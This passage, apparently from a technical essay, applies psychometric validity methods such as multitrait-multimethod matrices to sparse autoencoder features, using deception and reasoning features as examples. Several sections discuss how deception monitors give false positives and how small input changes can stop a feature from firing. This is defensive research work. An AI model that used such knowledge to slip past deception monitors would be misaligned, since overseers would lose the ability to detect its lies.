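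All five inert matches in the rerun had the same cause. The synthetic model stored some pairs of true features as opposite directions on one line, and the SAE learned one feature for each line. SAE features can't have negative activations, so each of these fired for one member of its pair and never for the other. Bal's matching rule ignored the sign of the cosine similarity, so it counted the SAE feature as a match for both, with similarities of up to 0.9998.

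Bal concludes that a feature can be useless for monitoring and still work for steering. Pushing the activation below zero raised the missing true feature, in one case by 310 times the average effect on the others. But the SAE would never produce a negative activation, and a matching rule that accounted for sign would have rejected all five pairs without any intervention. Still, a feature can match a concept's direction without firing when the concept is present, because cosine similarity compares only directions and the encoder determines when a feature fires. Checking whether it fires takes little effort and should come before any claim based on direction.

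### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

Detection and steering can disagree even when both tests work properly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which make the model write particular words. They project each feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of a token from the list after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

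In a sample of 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, features in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in late layers showed the reverse. Both scores were low in the middle layers, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

Two examples from Arad and colleagues show why the scores diverge. A feature in layer 8 that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". This effect fits the feature's label, but a test that counted only the word "primary" would miss it. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair. It may fire just before the word "hair" is due, which would make it hard to label from the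 activating tokens alone.

Both scores depend on a list of 20 tokens, so they suit concepts with their own vocabulary. A deception feature could score low on both and still be valid, because lies can use any words.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used descriptions instead of fixed token lists. An AI agent described what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, then revised descriptions that failed a test. Of 250 features in Gemma-2-2B, 215 had passing descriptions of both. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for 29.3% of these 215 features and different but related concepts for 63.7%. For the other 7%, the evidence did not establish a connection. One feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia, while another responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

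The 70.7% of features with different concepts are less of a problem for labels than the figure suggests. A language model has to predict what comes next, so a useful feature should often promote a continuation of its input instead of a repetition. The figure also depends on how finely Liu and colleagues divide concepts, since someone could reasonably group tourism and tourist destinations together. The 7% with no established connection are more worrying, because neither description would lead anyone to expect the other.

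Other researchers have seen internal measures of a concept agree with each other but not with the model's output. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) informally reports that some features strongly affected a classifier reading the model's activations but had no similar effect on the text it generated. It suggests that representing a concept and generating it are different abilities. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) gives an example in which adding a direction for "music" to the model's activations raised the share of music-related SAE features from 0% to 14.74%, but the text never mentioned music. The agreement between the direction and the SAE features is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding a direction tends to activate features with similar directions whether or not the model uses them.

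### What a disagreement means

Suppose the team's deception feature fires on annotated lies, but amplifying it doesn't make the model lie. This result has at least three possible explanations, and each needs a different follow-up:

| Explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The feature is invalid and tracks something else, such as secrecy | Try lies that involve no secret and secrets that involve no lie |
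| The steering test is invalid | Run the same test with an intervention already known to make this model lie |
| Recognising lies and telling them are different constructs | Check whether the feature affects the model's judgements about who is lying |

The last explanation has a parallel in language learning, where someone can understand far more French than they can speak. A listening test and a speaking test may both be valid and still rank students differently, because they measure different skills.

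This explanation is also the easiest to abuse, since a researcher could explain away any failed prediction by claiming that a second construct is involved. Cronbach and Meehl's rule about reinterpreted tests would require the team to show on fresh data that its feature agrees with other measures of recognising lies.

### Validating the comparison measure

A common comparison is between a feature's direction and a steering vector, which researchers usually compute as the average difference in activations between contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones. A low cosine similarity between the two might seem to count against the feature. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to doubt this. If $\mathbf{J}$ is the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to the activations,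 adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a vector $\mathbf{v}$ changes the outputs by about $\alpha\mathbf{J}\mathbf{v}$. For any direction $\mathbf{v}_0$ that the later layers ignore, $\mathbf{J}\mathbf{v}_0 = 0$, and therefore

$$\mathbf{J}(\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{v}_0) = \mathbf{J}\mathbf{v}$$

Infinitely many vectors then have the same effect. For example, suppose a model represents each text with two numbers and its later layers use only the first. Adding $(1, 1)$ has the same effect on the output as adding $(1, -3)$, but the cosine similarity between these vectors is $-0.45$. If one were a feature's direction and the other a steering vector, a researcher who compared directions would wrongly conclude that they had nothing in common.

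The argument applies to real models only if they have directions that the later layers ignore on every prompt, and Venkatesh and Kurapath don't establish that there are many. They estimated the size of the ignored space from activations on 200 prompts. Those activations can span at most 200 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, one of their models, so most of the space would have looked empty whether or not the later layers ignore it. Even if activations don't vary along a direction, the later layers might still respond to a change along it.

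Their behavioural experiments are suggestive but open to other explanations. For five traits and two models, they computed one steering vector from average differences and another from the direction of greatest variance. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet classifiers detected little difference between the resulting texts. In the most extreme case, two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions produced similar sentiment, but this would also happen if neither changed sentiment much. In a separate test, adding a perpendicular vector of equal length changed the model's raw output scores by amounts ranging from about half the effect of steering to slightly more than that effect, so the outputs were far from identical even if the classifiers didn't detect the difference.

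A low cosine similarity between a feature and a steering vector is weak evidence against the feature, because the steering vector may not be the one correct direction. Comparing what the two do on new texts is more informative. Computing the steering vector separately from two halves of the prompts also tests whether it is reliable. If the two resulting vectors differ substantially, no feature can be expected to match both.

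Bal computed directions for 83 concepts in GPT-2 small, using only eight positive and eight negative prompts for each. Just seven concepts had a matching feature with a similarity of at least 0.5. In one of those seven cases, the feature never fired, but the sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely (the 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 58%). A single feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. That feature may mix unrelated concepts, or the concept directions may share an error from the prompts. Bal leaves the question open.

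Makelov and colleagues addressed this problem by testing their supervised dictionary before using it to judge SAEs. They replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and checked that GPT-2 still predicted the correct name. They also confirmed that its performance dropped when they removed the reconstructions, and that editing one attribute did not change the others. When an SAE then did worse than the supervised dictionary, they had good reason to attribute the difference to the SAE.

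## Whether a feature tells its concept apart from similar ones

A feature can match human annotations and steer the model as expected, yet respond just as strongly to concepts that resemble its own. A deception feature, for example, might respond as strongly to secrecy, fiction or honest error as it does to deception. To rule this out, researchers need discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure doesn't track concepts it should be distinct from.

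The excerpts that activate a feature most strongly can't provide this evidence, because they often share several themes, and texts with only one of those themes may be too rare to appear among them. Suppose a feature responds only to secrecy, and 95% of the secretive passages in the corpus also contain a lie. If the top ten examples are typical secretive passages, the chance that all ten contain a lie is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. If they all do, the labeller would probably write "deception", and none of the examples would contradict that label.

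### Hard cases for a deception feature

Researchers therefore have to collect texts that resemble deception without being deceptive:

| Text | What it shares with deception | Why it isn't deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Characters lie, and the events never happened | The author isn't trying to mislead the reader |
| Sarcasm | The statement is false, and the speaker knows it | The speaker expects the listener to notice |
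| Honest error | The statement is false | The speaker believes it |

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, excludes honest uncertainty, openly admitted gaps, and cases where an agent relies on a corrupted result from a software tool without reason to suspect it. These cases are useful tests because, as in the car salesman example, what the speaker knows may be the only difference between a lie and an honest error.

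Fiction is harder to classify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that one could argue fictional text isn't false at all. The classification also depends on what "deception" means in the feature's label, since a feature for the model's own deception shouldn't fire when a user has asked for a crime novel.

*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing deception probes on honest answers that looked deceptive, including sarcasm, role-play, translations and replies to requests for wrong answers only. The probes often had high false-positive rates. Because the probes were classifiers trained on labeled examples, the result doesn't apply directly to SAE features. But SAE training doesn't teach a feature to ignore sarcasm either, so a team using a deception feature would need to run the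 same test on it.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025), an exploratory study, examined features from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Features labeled for betrayal, political lies and secrecy in relationships all came up consistently, so a search for "deception" features finds several different concepts. The researchers then turned features up and down and found only three cases that affected lying. In one, amplifying a feature labeled as articles and linking words in formal declarations made the model produce guilt-laden admissions. The labels were therefore a poor guide to which features affected deception.

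### Reasoning features that respond to words

Reasoning text often contains words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a "reasoning" feature might respond only to the vocabulary. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they picked the 100 features whose activations differed most between written-out reasoning and ordinary text, then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into the ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active.

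This range includes small effects. Ma and colleagues counted any significant increase with a Cohen's $d$ of at least 0.2, where $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. They also used the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens, which makes finding an effect more likely. In the 14 combinations for which the main text gives full results, 23–66% of features showed a large effect, with $d$ of at least 0.8. Even that share is a serious problem for the label, because inserting a few words doesn't turn ordinary text into reasoning.

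Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the remaining features with a language model that searched for counterexamples. The model wrote text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased reasoning so that the feature barely activated. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped after three counterexamples of each kind, which is a very strict standard that a feature could fail even if it was right on 95% of ordinary texts. The result shows that these features are unreliable under a determined search for errors, but it doesn't give their error rate in normal use. Ma and colleagues also leave open that reasoning may be spread over many features.

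Their theory gives one reason why SAEs might favour words. Suppose every reasoning text has a cue with strength 1 along one direction, while the rest of the reasoning varies from text to text and has the same total strength spread over 100 other directions. Each of those directions then has a typical strength of only 0.1. If the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, the sparsity penalty turns a strength $c_j$ into an activation of size

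$$|z_j| = \max\left(|c_j| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

With $\lambda/2 = 0.3$, the cue keeps an activation of 0.7. The other strengths are set to zero unless they exceed three times their typical size, and Ma and colleagues' bound implies that less than 0.3% of their total squared strength remains. The model is idealised because it assumes perpendicular directions, which real dictionaries don't have, but it shows how a penalty on activations can preserve a word and discard the reasoning around it.

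A different training method can reduce this problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single tokens. They chose one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning and tested it on rewritten passages. For backtracking, meaning the revision of a plan, the four possible cases look like this:

| | Cue word present | Cue word absent |
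|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | "Wait, the road is closed, so we'll take the train" | "The road is closed, so we'll take the train" |
| No backtracking | "Please wait by the entrance" | "The entrance is on the left" |

One of the passage-level designs detected 66% of backtracking passages without cue words, while both token-level designs detected under 5%. The rewritten passages were especially hard for the token-level designs, because Wang and colleagues had taken words that activated those designs' features out of the passages with reasoning and left such words in the passages without it. Even so, the token-level designs did worse than a feature that never fired would have. Such a feature would score 50% on the average of the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages correctly rejected, while the token-level designs scored 46.6% and 25.9%.

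### Absorption and splitting

A feature can also miss instances of its concept when a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with the first letters of words, where the correct answer is always clear. They prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of words and compared SAE features with probes trained to recognise each letter.

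One feature in layer 3 appeared to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. This feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the first feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the letter.

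Two ablations confirmed this. Switching off the "short" feature affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other. After the researchers removed the S direction from that feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The feature for "short" had therefore absorbed the information that the word starts with S. Training rewards this arrangement because it needs one active feature instead of two, as the example of law and contracts showed.

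The label "starts with S" still looks right because the words that activate the feature do start with S. But the feature fails to activate on some S words, such as "short", and a reader looking at the list has no reason to check for that word. Similarly, a deception feature could miss forged invoices because a feature for invoice fraud had absorbed them, and the deception feature's top examples would look just as convincing.

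Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, so adding features to get more specific concepts can make general ones less reliable. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main features don't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by later layers the model has moved the information about the letter to other tokens.

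Feature splitting is usually less harmful than absorption. One dictionary had separate features for uppercase and lowercase L, and someone who wants all words with L can use both. Absorption is harder to repair because the missing cases may be scattered among many features with unrelated labels. Chanin and colleagues detect splits by adding a second feature to a simple classifier and checking whether its F1 score rises by more than 0.03.

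SAE designers still use these first-letter tests. Cao and colleagues count a feature as representing a letter if its F1 score is above 0.4. This is a low threshold, since a feature would pass if it fired on just over a quarter of the words starting with that letter and on nothing else. First letters are unusually well defined, so a low absorption rate on this task doesn't guarantee a low rate for a concept like deception.

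### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary has less absorption, but it can mix two correlated concepts together when it has room for only one of them. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*.

In one of their examples, a general concept appears alone in 30% of inputs and together with a more specific one in another 10%. The concepts have perpendicular directions of length one, and the SAE has a single feature, whose encoder and decoder share one direction. If that direction is at an angle $\theta$ to the general concept, the average squared error is

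$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The error is 0.10 at the correct direction, $\theta = 0$, but reaches its minimum of 0.07 at about 17 degrees. Training therefore mixes some of the specific concept into the feature. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help because the feature is active on the same inputs either way.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for low reconstruction error |
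| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |
| Relation between concepts | One always implies the other | Any correlation |
| Result | The general feature misses some cases | The feature contains part of another concept |

To look for hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 features to trained dictionaries and continued training. If an old feature had contained part of a new one's concept, its direction should shift along the new feature's direction. They compared this shift with what random directions would give. For Gemma-2-2B, hedging was severe in dictionaries with up to 4,096 features and remained above zero even with 65,536.

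The results for the widest dictionaries are less certain. Random directions cover the whole activation space, while learned directions and ordinary training drift are probably both concentrated where activations vary most. Some of the remaining shift could therefore be drift. The steep rise in narrow dictionaries is more convincing. So is a case where a new feature for CSS stylesheets appeared and the old feature that lost the most of its direction was one for "rel", the HTML attribute web pages use to link to stylesheets.

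No dictionary size avoids both absorption and hedging. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but some parts of the dictionary must reconstruct the input alone, and these parts are more prone to hedging because they are narrow. Giving them less weight in the loss improved several benchmark scores, though the researchers don't expect one setting to suit every feature.

Another option is to train SAEs on a narrower range of text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained up to 20% more variance than general ones and had specific features, such as one for infectious mononucleosis. This approach requires knowing in advance which texts matter, which is easier for medicine than for deception.

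### The features that contribute most

Absorption and hedging can affect any feature, but some features matter more to an explanation than others. Zhang and Wang measure a feature's dominance, its share of all activation on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on input $x$. They averaged this share over inputs and divided each dictionary's features into four groups, from most to least dominant. To test a label, they gave a language model three excerpts with low, medium and high activation, and asked it to rank them using only the label. Guessing would get the exact order right one time in six.

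Across more than 600 SAEs, the labels of the most dominant quarter of features gave the right order 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The most dominant features also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (features whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7) as the average active feature.

The difference in interpretability was statistically clear but small for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, at about 5 to 6 percentage points, and not significant for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. The labeller's difficulty with common features can't fully explain the gap, because it remained when Zhang and Wang compared features that fired equally often. In synthetic data, where no language model was involved, dominant features were also less likely to fire within a single true concept.

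Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation. But dominance measures only a feature's share of the SAE's activation, and a large activation doesn't necessarily have a large effect on later layers. The finding is most relevant to people who explain a model's answer by listing its most active features.

### Small changes to the input

If a feature represents a concept, rewording a text without changing its meaning should leave the feature's activation roughly the same. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed one token in short texts and compared the most active features before and after. When they searched for the most disruptive change, they could replace most of these features and switch many chosen features on or off. Probes on the model's own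 activations still detected the general topic or sentiment almost as well as before, so the change had affected the SAE's features much more than the information in the model.

Ordinary rewording had less effect. Replacing a word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active features but didn't switch any of the selected individual features on or off. Some of that 30% is expected, because a feature for a particular word should stop firing when that word is replaced. The texts were also short, at most about 30 tokens, so one word was a substantial part of each.

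If someone may be trying to avoid detection, a team monitoring a model therefore needs more than a deception feature that responds consistently to synonyms. The team would also need to search for harmless-looking changes that stop the feature from activating.

### How much overlap is acceptable

A valid feature will often correlate with related concepts because the concepts are correlated. Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts, of which 400 involve secrets, 100 involve deception, and 80 involve both. A perfect deception feature would fire on 20% of the secretive texts but only about 3% of the others. The feature should correlate with secrecy in this test set, and one that didn't would miss some of the deceptive texts.

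A perfect deception feature would not fire on any of the 320 texts that involve secrets but no deception. If it fires on many of these but on few texts that involve neither concept, it is responding to secrecy. A multitrait-multimethod matrix extends this comparison to several concepts at once.

When one concept includes another, the feature for the broader concept should fire on every example of the narrower one. Every lie is deceptive, so a deception feature should fire on all lies, but a feature for lies shouldn't fire on every forged document. Some boundaries are also unclear to people. If annotators disagree about whether 10% of omissions are deceptive, a feature's "errors" on those texts are weak evidence of its quality. The team should decide how to treat such cases before looking at the activations, or it could redraw the boundary to suit the feature.

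### Concepts that people have not named

Someone defending a feature could reply that its apparent errors are instances of a real concept that has no common name. For example, a "deception" feature that also fires on magic tricks, poker bluffs and surprise parties may track attempts to control what another person believes. That concept is coherent, and language models have no obvious reason to use only the concepts that English has names for.

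This reinterpretation, like any other, needs support from new texts. If they support it, the feature is coherent, but "deception" is still the wrong label and a monitoring team would still get false alarms from magic tricks. Reinterpretation is much less convincing for "starts with S, except 'short'", because that exception has a known cause in SAE training and the model still uses the fact that "short" starts with S.

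Effects on later layers can also help show whether a strange boundary reflects the model's own concepts. Zhang and Wang found one feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The two fired together on only 7 of the 366 tokens that activated either, but their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations changed its predictions in nearly the same way. The SAE seems to have split one effect between two grammatical contexts here, even though the features look like separate concepts based on when they fire. The experiment used only 18 prompts of one type, so the features could still have different effects elsewhere.

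## Multitrait-multimethod designs for dictionary features

A correlation of 0.45 between a deception feature and a probe trained to detect deception would be encouraging if the feature correlated at 0.10 with everything else, but worrying if it correlated at 0.60 with a feature for fiction. Convergent and discriminant evidence are therefore most useful when they come from the same study and the same texts. Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to provide both at once, and researchers could build one for dictionary features.

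### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

To build the matrix, researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and correlate every score with every other. Each score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method, so two scores could correlate highly because they share either one. Separating these explanations requires at least two traits and two methods.

Campbell and Fiske illustrate this with made-up numbers for traits A, B and C. The table shows the part of their matrix that covers two methods, where A1 is trait A measured by method 1.

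| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0.89) | | | | | |
| B1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | | | |
| C1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | (0.76) | | | |
| A2 | **0.57** | 0.22 | 0.09 | (0.93) | | |
| B2 | 0.22 | **0.57** | 0.10 | 0.68 | (0.94) | |
| C2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.46** | 0.59 | 0.58 | (0.84) |

It contains four kinds of values:

- The reliability diagonal, in parentheses, shows how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself.
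- The validity diagonal, in bold, shows how well two methods agree about the same trait.
- Heterotrait-monomethod correlations, such as 0.51 between A1 and B1, compare different traits measured in the same way.
- Heterotrait-heteromethod correlations, such as 0.22 between A1 and B2, compare scores that share neither trait nor method.

Campbell and Fiske read the matrix by four criteria, which had no short names in their paper:

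| Criterion | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The validity values are clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing | Met |
| Discrimination across methods | Each validity value is higher than the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method | Met |
| Discrimination within a method | A score correlates more with another method's score for the same trait than with its own method's scores for other traits | Met by method 1, failed by method 2 |
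| Consistent pattern | The traits relate to each other in the same way whichever methods measure them | Met, since A and B always correlate most |

Method 2 fails because A2 correlates at 0.68 with B2 but only 0.57 with A1. Campbell and Fiske thought this failure was typical of research on individual differences, and the real matrices they collected were often much worse. In one from the 1930s, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

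Another of their examples shows how relying on a single method can mislead. In interviews, people's attitudes toward their fathers and their bosses correlated at 0.64, which seems to support the idea of a general attitude toward authority. But interview and checklist measures of attitudes toward the boss correlated at −0.10. The 0.64 correlation could therefore have come largely from the interview method.

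Weak correlations between scores for different traits mean little unless scores for the same trait correlate more strongly. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automatic methods of inferring psychological traits from text. Scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, and scores for different traits correlated about as weakly. The paper takes the weak correlations between different traits as a sign that neither method confuses them, but random scores would also correlate weakly.

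### Concepts, texts and methods

In a psychological study, each person receives a score on every trait from every method. For dictionary features, texts replace people and concepts replace traits.

The researcher chooses the concepts before looking at any activations. A test of a deception feature needs closely related concepts, such as fiction and sarcasm. Campbell and Fiske also recommend including traits that should be independent of each other, so a concept such as chemistry would also be useful.

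The researcher then collects texts that vary on every concept. If only three texts in a thousand are sarcastic, correlations with sarcasm will be imprecise and probably low, however good the measures are. A better collection includes texts with every combination of the concepts, such as honest memoirs, novels about liars, and forged invoices.

Interpretability researchers can choose how often concepts appear together in their test data, an advantage over psychologists, who can't control which children are honest or polite. If each combination of deception and fiction appears equally often, the two concepts are uncorrelated. Any correlation between deception scores and fiction scores must then come from the measures or from something the researcher failed to balance, such as topic.

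The results will still depend on the texts. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression prediction, built a matrix of nine symptoms and five protocols. In its Chinese-language data, the average correlation was 0.84 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.51 for different symptoms under the same protocol. In its English-language data, these averages were 0.55 and 0.05. *EviDial* doesn't attribute the gap to language, because the data sets also differed in other ways. A feature matrix based on novels and emails might likewise differ considerably from one based on chatbot conversations.

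Each concept then needs a score from every method:

| Method | Score for one text | Repeat measurement for reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Feature activation | The feature's highest activation on any token | The same feature on a paraphrase |
| Supervised probe | The output of a classifier that learned the concept from other texts | The same probe on a paraphrase |
| Human annotation | The average rating from a panel | Ratings from a second panel |
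| Ablation effect | How much switching off the feature lowers the model's probability of answering that the text involves deception | The same question in different words |

The ablation effect needs special care because it depends on the activation. When a feature doesn't fire on a text, switching it off changes nothing, so both scores are zero. The two methods therefore agree on every such text, even if the feature has nothing to do with deception.

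For example, the inert features that Bal found never fired, so their activations would have agreed perfectly with the effects of ablating them. To use ablation as a separate method, a researcher should correlate its effects with activation only on texts where the feature fires.

### What counts as a different method

Campbell and Fiske use the term method variance for the part of a score's variation that comes from how researchers measured it. A simple model shows how it affects the matrix. Suppose the score for trait $i$ by method $j$ is

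$$X_{ij} = \lambda T_i + \mu M_j + E_{ij}$$

where $T_i$ is the trait, $M_j$ is whatever method $j$ adds to all its scores, and $E_{ij}$ is random error. If $X$, $T$ and $M$ each have a variance of 1, then $\lambda^2$ is the trait's share of the variation in the score and $\mu^2$ is the method's share. If two traits correlate at $\phi$ and the methods are unrelated to the traits and to each other, the model gives these correlations:

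| Scores share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The trait only | $\lambda^2$ |
| The method only | $\lambda^2\phi + \mu^2$ |
| Neither | $\lambda^2\phi$ |

Subtracting the last row from the one above it leaves $\mu^2$. In Campbell and Fiske's example, the difference between 0.51 and 0.22 suggests that method variance makes up about 29% of the variation in scores from method 1. Discrimination within a method requires $\lambda^2(1-\phi) > \mu^2$, which is harder to satisfy for similar concepts. If the trait's share of the variance is 0.5 and the method's is 0.2, unrelated concepts pass easily, but concepts that correlate at 0.7 fail because $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$, which is less than 0.2.

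Text length is an obvious source of method variance in feature activations. A longer text gives every feature more chances to reach a high value, so the highest activations of unrelated features tend to rise together. Human ratings are subject to the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect raises their ratings in others. Campbell and Fiske cite a study from 1920 in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at an implausible 0.63.

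*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats raters as methods and qualities such as coherence and relevance as traits. It found a related problem in computer-written summaries, where human ratings did not separate the intended qualities cleanly. Annotation is therefore another method to test in the matrix, and it would help to have different people rate deception, fiction and sarcasm.

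Training with a second seed repeats the same method because the design and the loss stay the same, so agreement between seeds belongs on the reliability diagonal. Any systematic mistake caused by the loss will probably appear in both runs, as with the law feature that misses contracts.

Two SAE designs, such as TopK and JumpReLU, differ only slightly as methods. Agreement between them makes it less likely that the feature is an artifact of one way of enforcing sparsity. But both designs reconstruct the same activations with few active features, which favors a contract feature that absorbs the legal information in contracts. A probe is more independent because it has no sparsity penalty of this kind, and human annotation is more independent still.

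Methods that look different can also share a labeller. For example, one language model might select the deception feature, write the probe's training labels and annotate the test texts. If it labels irony as lying, it may select a feature that responds to irony, train the probe to do the same, and then mark both as correct. This shared error is worse than ordinary method variance, which mainly raises correlations between different concepts, because it also raises the validity values and makes a bad feature look valid.

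*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) took two precautions against a similar problem. It used human ratings as its main criterion, since language-model judges might share biases with the models they rate, and it didn't let judges rate models from their own provider. A feature study should also keep the model that selects features away from the annotations.

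### An invented matrix for deception, fiction and sarcasm

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a team scores 300 texts for deception, fiction and sarcasm, using a feature, a probe and a panel of annotators for each concept. The team leaves out ablation because its results agree with activation by construction. The table shows the part of the matrix that involves the features, with reliabilities in parentheses and validity values in bold.

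| Measure | Deception feature | Fiction feature | Sarcasm feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception feature | (0.80) | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Fiction feature | 0.60 | (0.80) | 0.49 |
| Sarcasm feature | 0.51 | 0.49 | (0.80) |
| Deception probe | **0.45** | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Fiction probe | 0.18 | **0.49** | 0.07 |
| Sarcasm probe | 0.09 | 0.07 | **0.43** |
| Deception annotation | **0.40** | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Fiction annotation | 0.18 | **0.48** | 0.07 |
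| Sarcasm annotation | 0.08 | 0.06 | **0.38** |

The deception feature meets the convergence criterion, correlating at 0.45 with the deception probe and 0.40 with the annotations. It also discriminates across methods, because its correlations with other methods' measures of fiction and sarcasm are at most 0.18. But it doesn't discriminate within its own method, where it correlates more strongly with the fiction feature (0.60) and the sarcasm feature (0.51) than it does with any other measure of deception.

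Noise in the scores doesn't explain this failure. Suppose the reliabilities are 0.90 for the probe and 0.85 for the annotations. Spearman's attenuation formula then gives corrected correlations of

$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.90}} \approx 0.53 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.40}{\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.85}} \approx 0.49$$

The same correction raises the correlation with the fiction feature from 0.60 to 0.75, so the gap widens. Correcting only the validity values would have made the feature look better than it is.

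Checking the consistent-pattern criterion requires the correlations within the other methods. Suppose the annotations correlate at 0.32 for deception and fiction, 0.16 for deception and sarcasm, and 0.14 for fiction and sarcasm. The correlations among the three features follow the same order, so the criterion is met. However, the average correlation is 0.53 for the features and 0.21 for the annotations. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison of averages as a further guideline, and here it suggests a large method effect in the features.

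The team should conclude that the feature contains some information specific to deception, but that its activation is a poor measure of deception. Most of the 0.60 can't come from a real response to fiction, because the deception feature correlates at only 0.18 with the probe and annotator measures of fiction. Something seems to raise all three features together without affecting the other methods. If the cause is text length, a monitoring system that flags the highest activations will mostly flag long texts.

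The next step would be to repeat the study with texts of equal length. The team could also subtract each text's average activation across many features, much as *EviDial* subtracted each participant's average. In *EviDial*, this lowered the average correlation between different symptoms under the same protocol from 0.309 to −0.069, but lowered the average for the same symptom under different protocols only from 0.738 to 0.620. Subtracting an average also creates negative correlations of its own. If the scores are equally variable and equally correlated, the resulting correlation is −0.125 with nine scores but −0.5 with three, so the team would need far more than three features.

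If the deception feature correlated at 0.45 with annotations of fiction, it would also fail to discriminate across methods, and the label itself would be in doubt. The feature would be responding to fiction at least as strongly as to deception, and controlling for text length wouldn't fix that.

Counting seeds as methods would have hidden the failure. In the study by Lim and colleagues, matched features from different seeds typically correlated at about 0.90. A correlation that high on the validity diagonal would exceed 0.60, so the deception feature would seem to pass.

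### Existing attempts

The most direct attempt at a multitrait-multimethod design for SAE features is on Mechanistic Validity, a website with a framework for judging claims about the inner workings of neural networks. The site has no named author, and its taxonomy page lists its last update as 16 May 2026. Its *Case Study* of SAE features includes a matrix for comparing two SAE seeds, a probe and an analysis of the model's weights. The entry for the two seeds is "low-moderate", a verbal description of how much their dictionaries overlap. Every other comparison has a question mark.

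Even if complete, the table wouldn't be a multitrait-multimethod matrix. It has no separate traits, so it can't provide discriminant evidence, and it counts the two seeds as different methods. Elsewhere, the case study identifies the right gap, which is that researchers rarely check whether a "deception" feature stays inactive on sarcasm and fiction. Its claim that no comparisons between methods exist is too strong, since Klotz and colleagues compared SAE features with human annotations, though they didn't fully cross concepts with methods.

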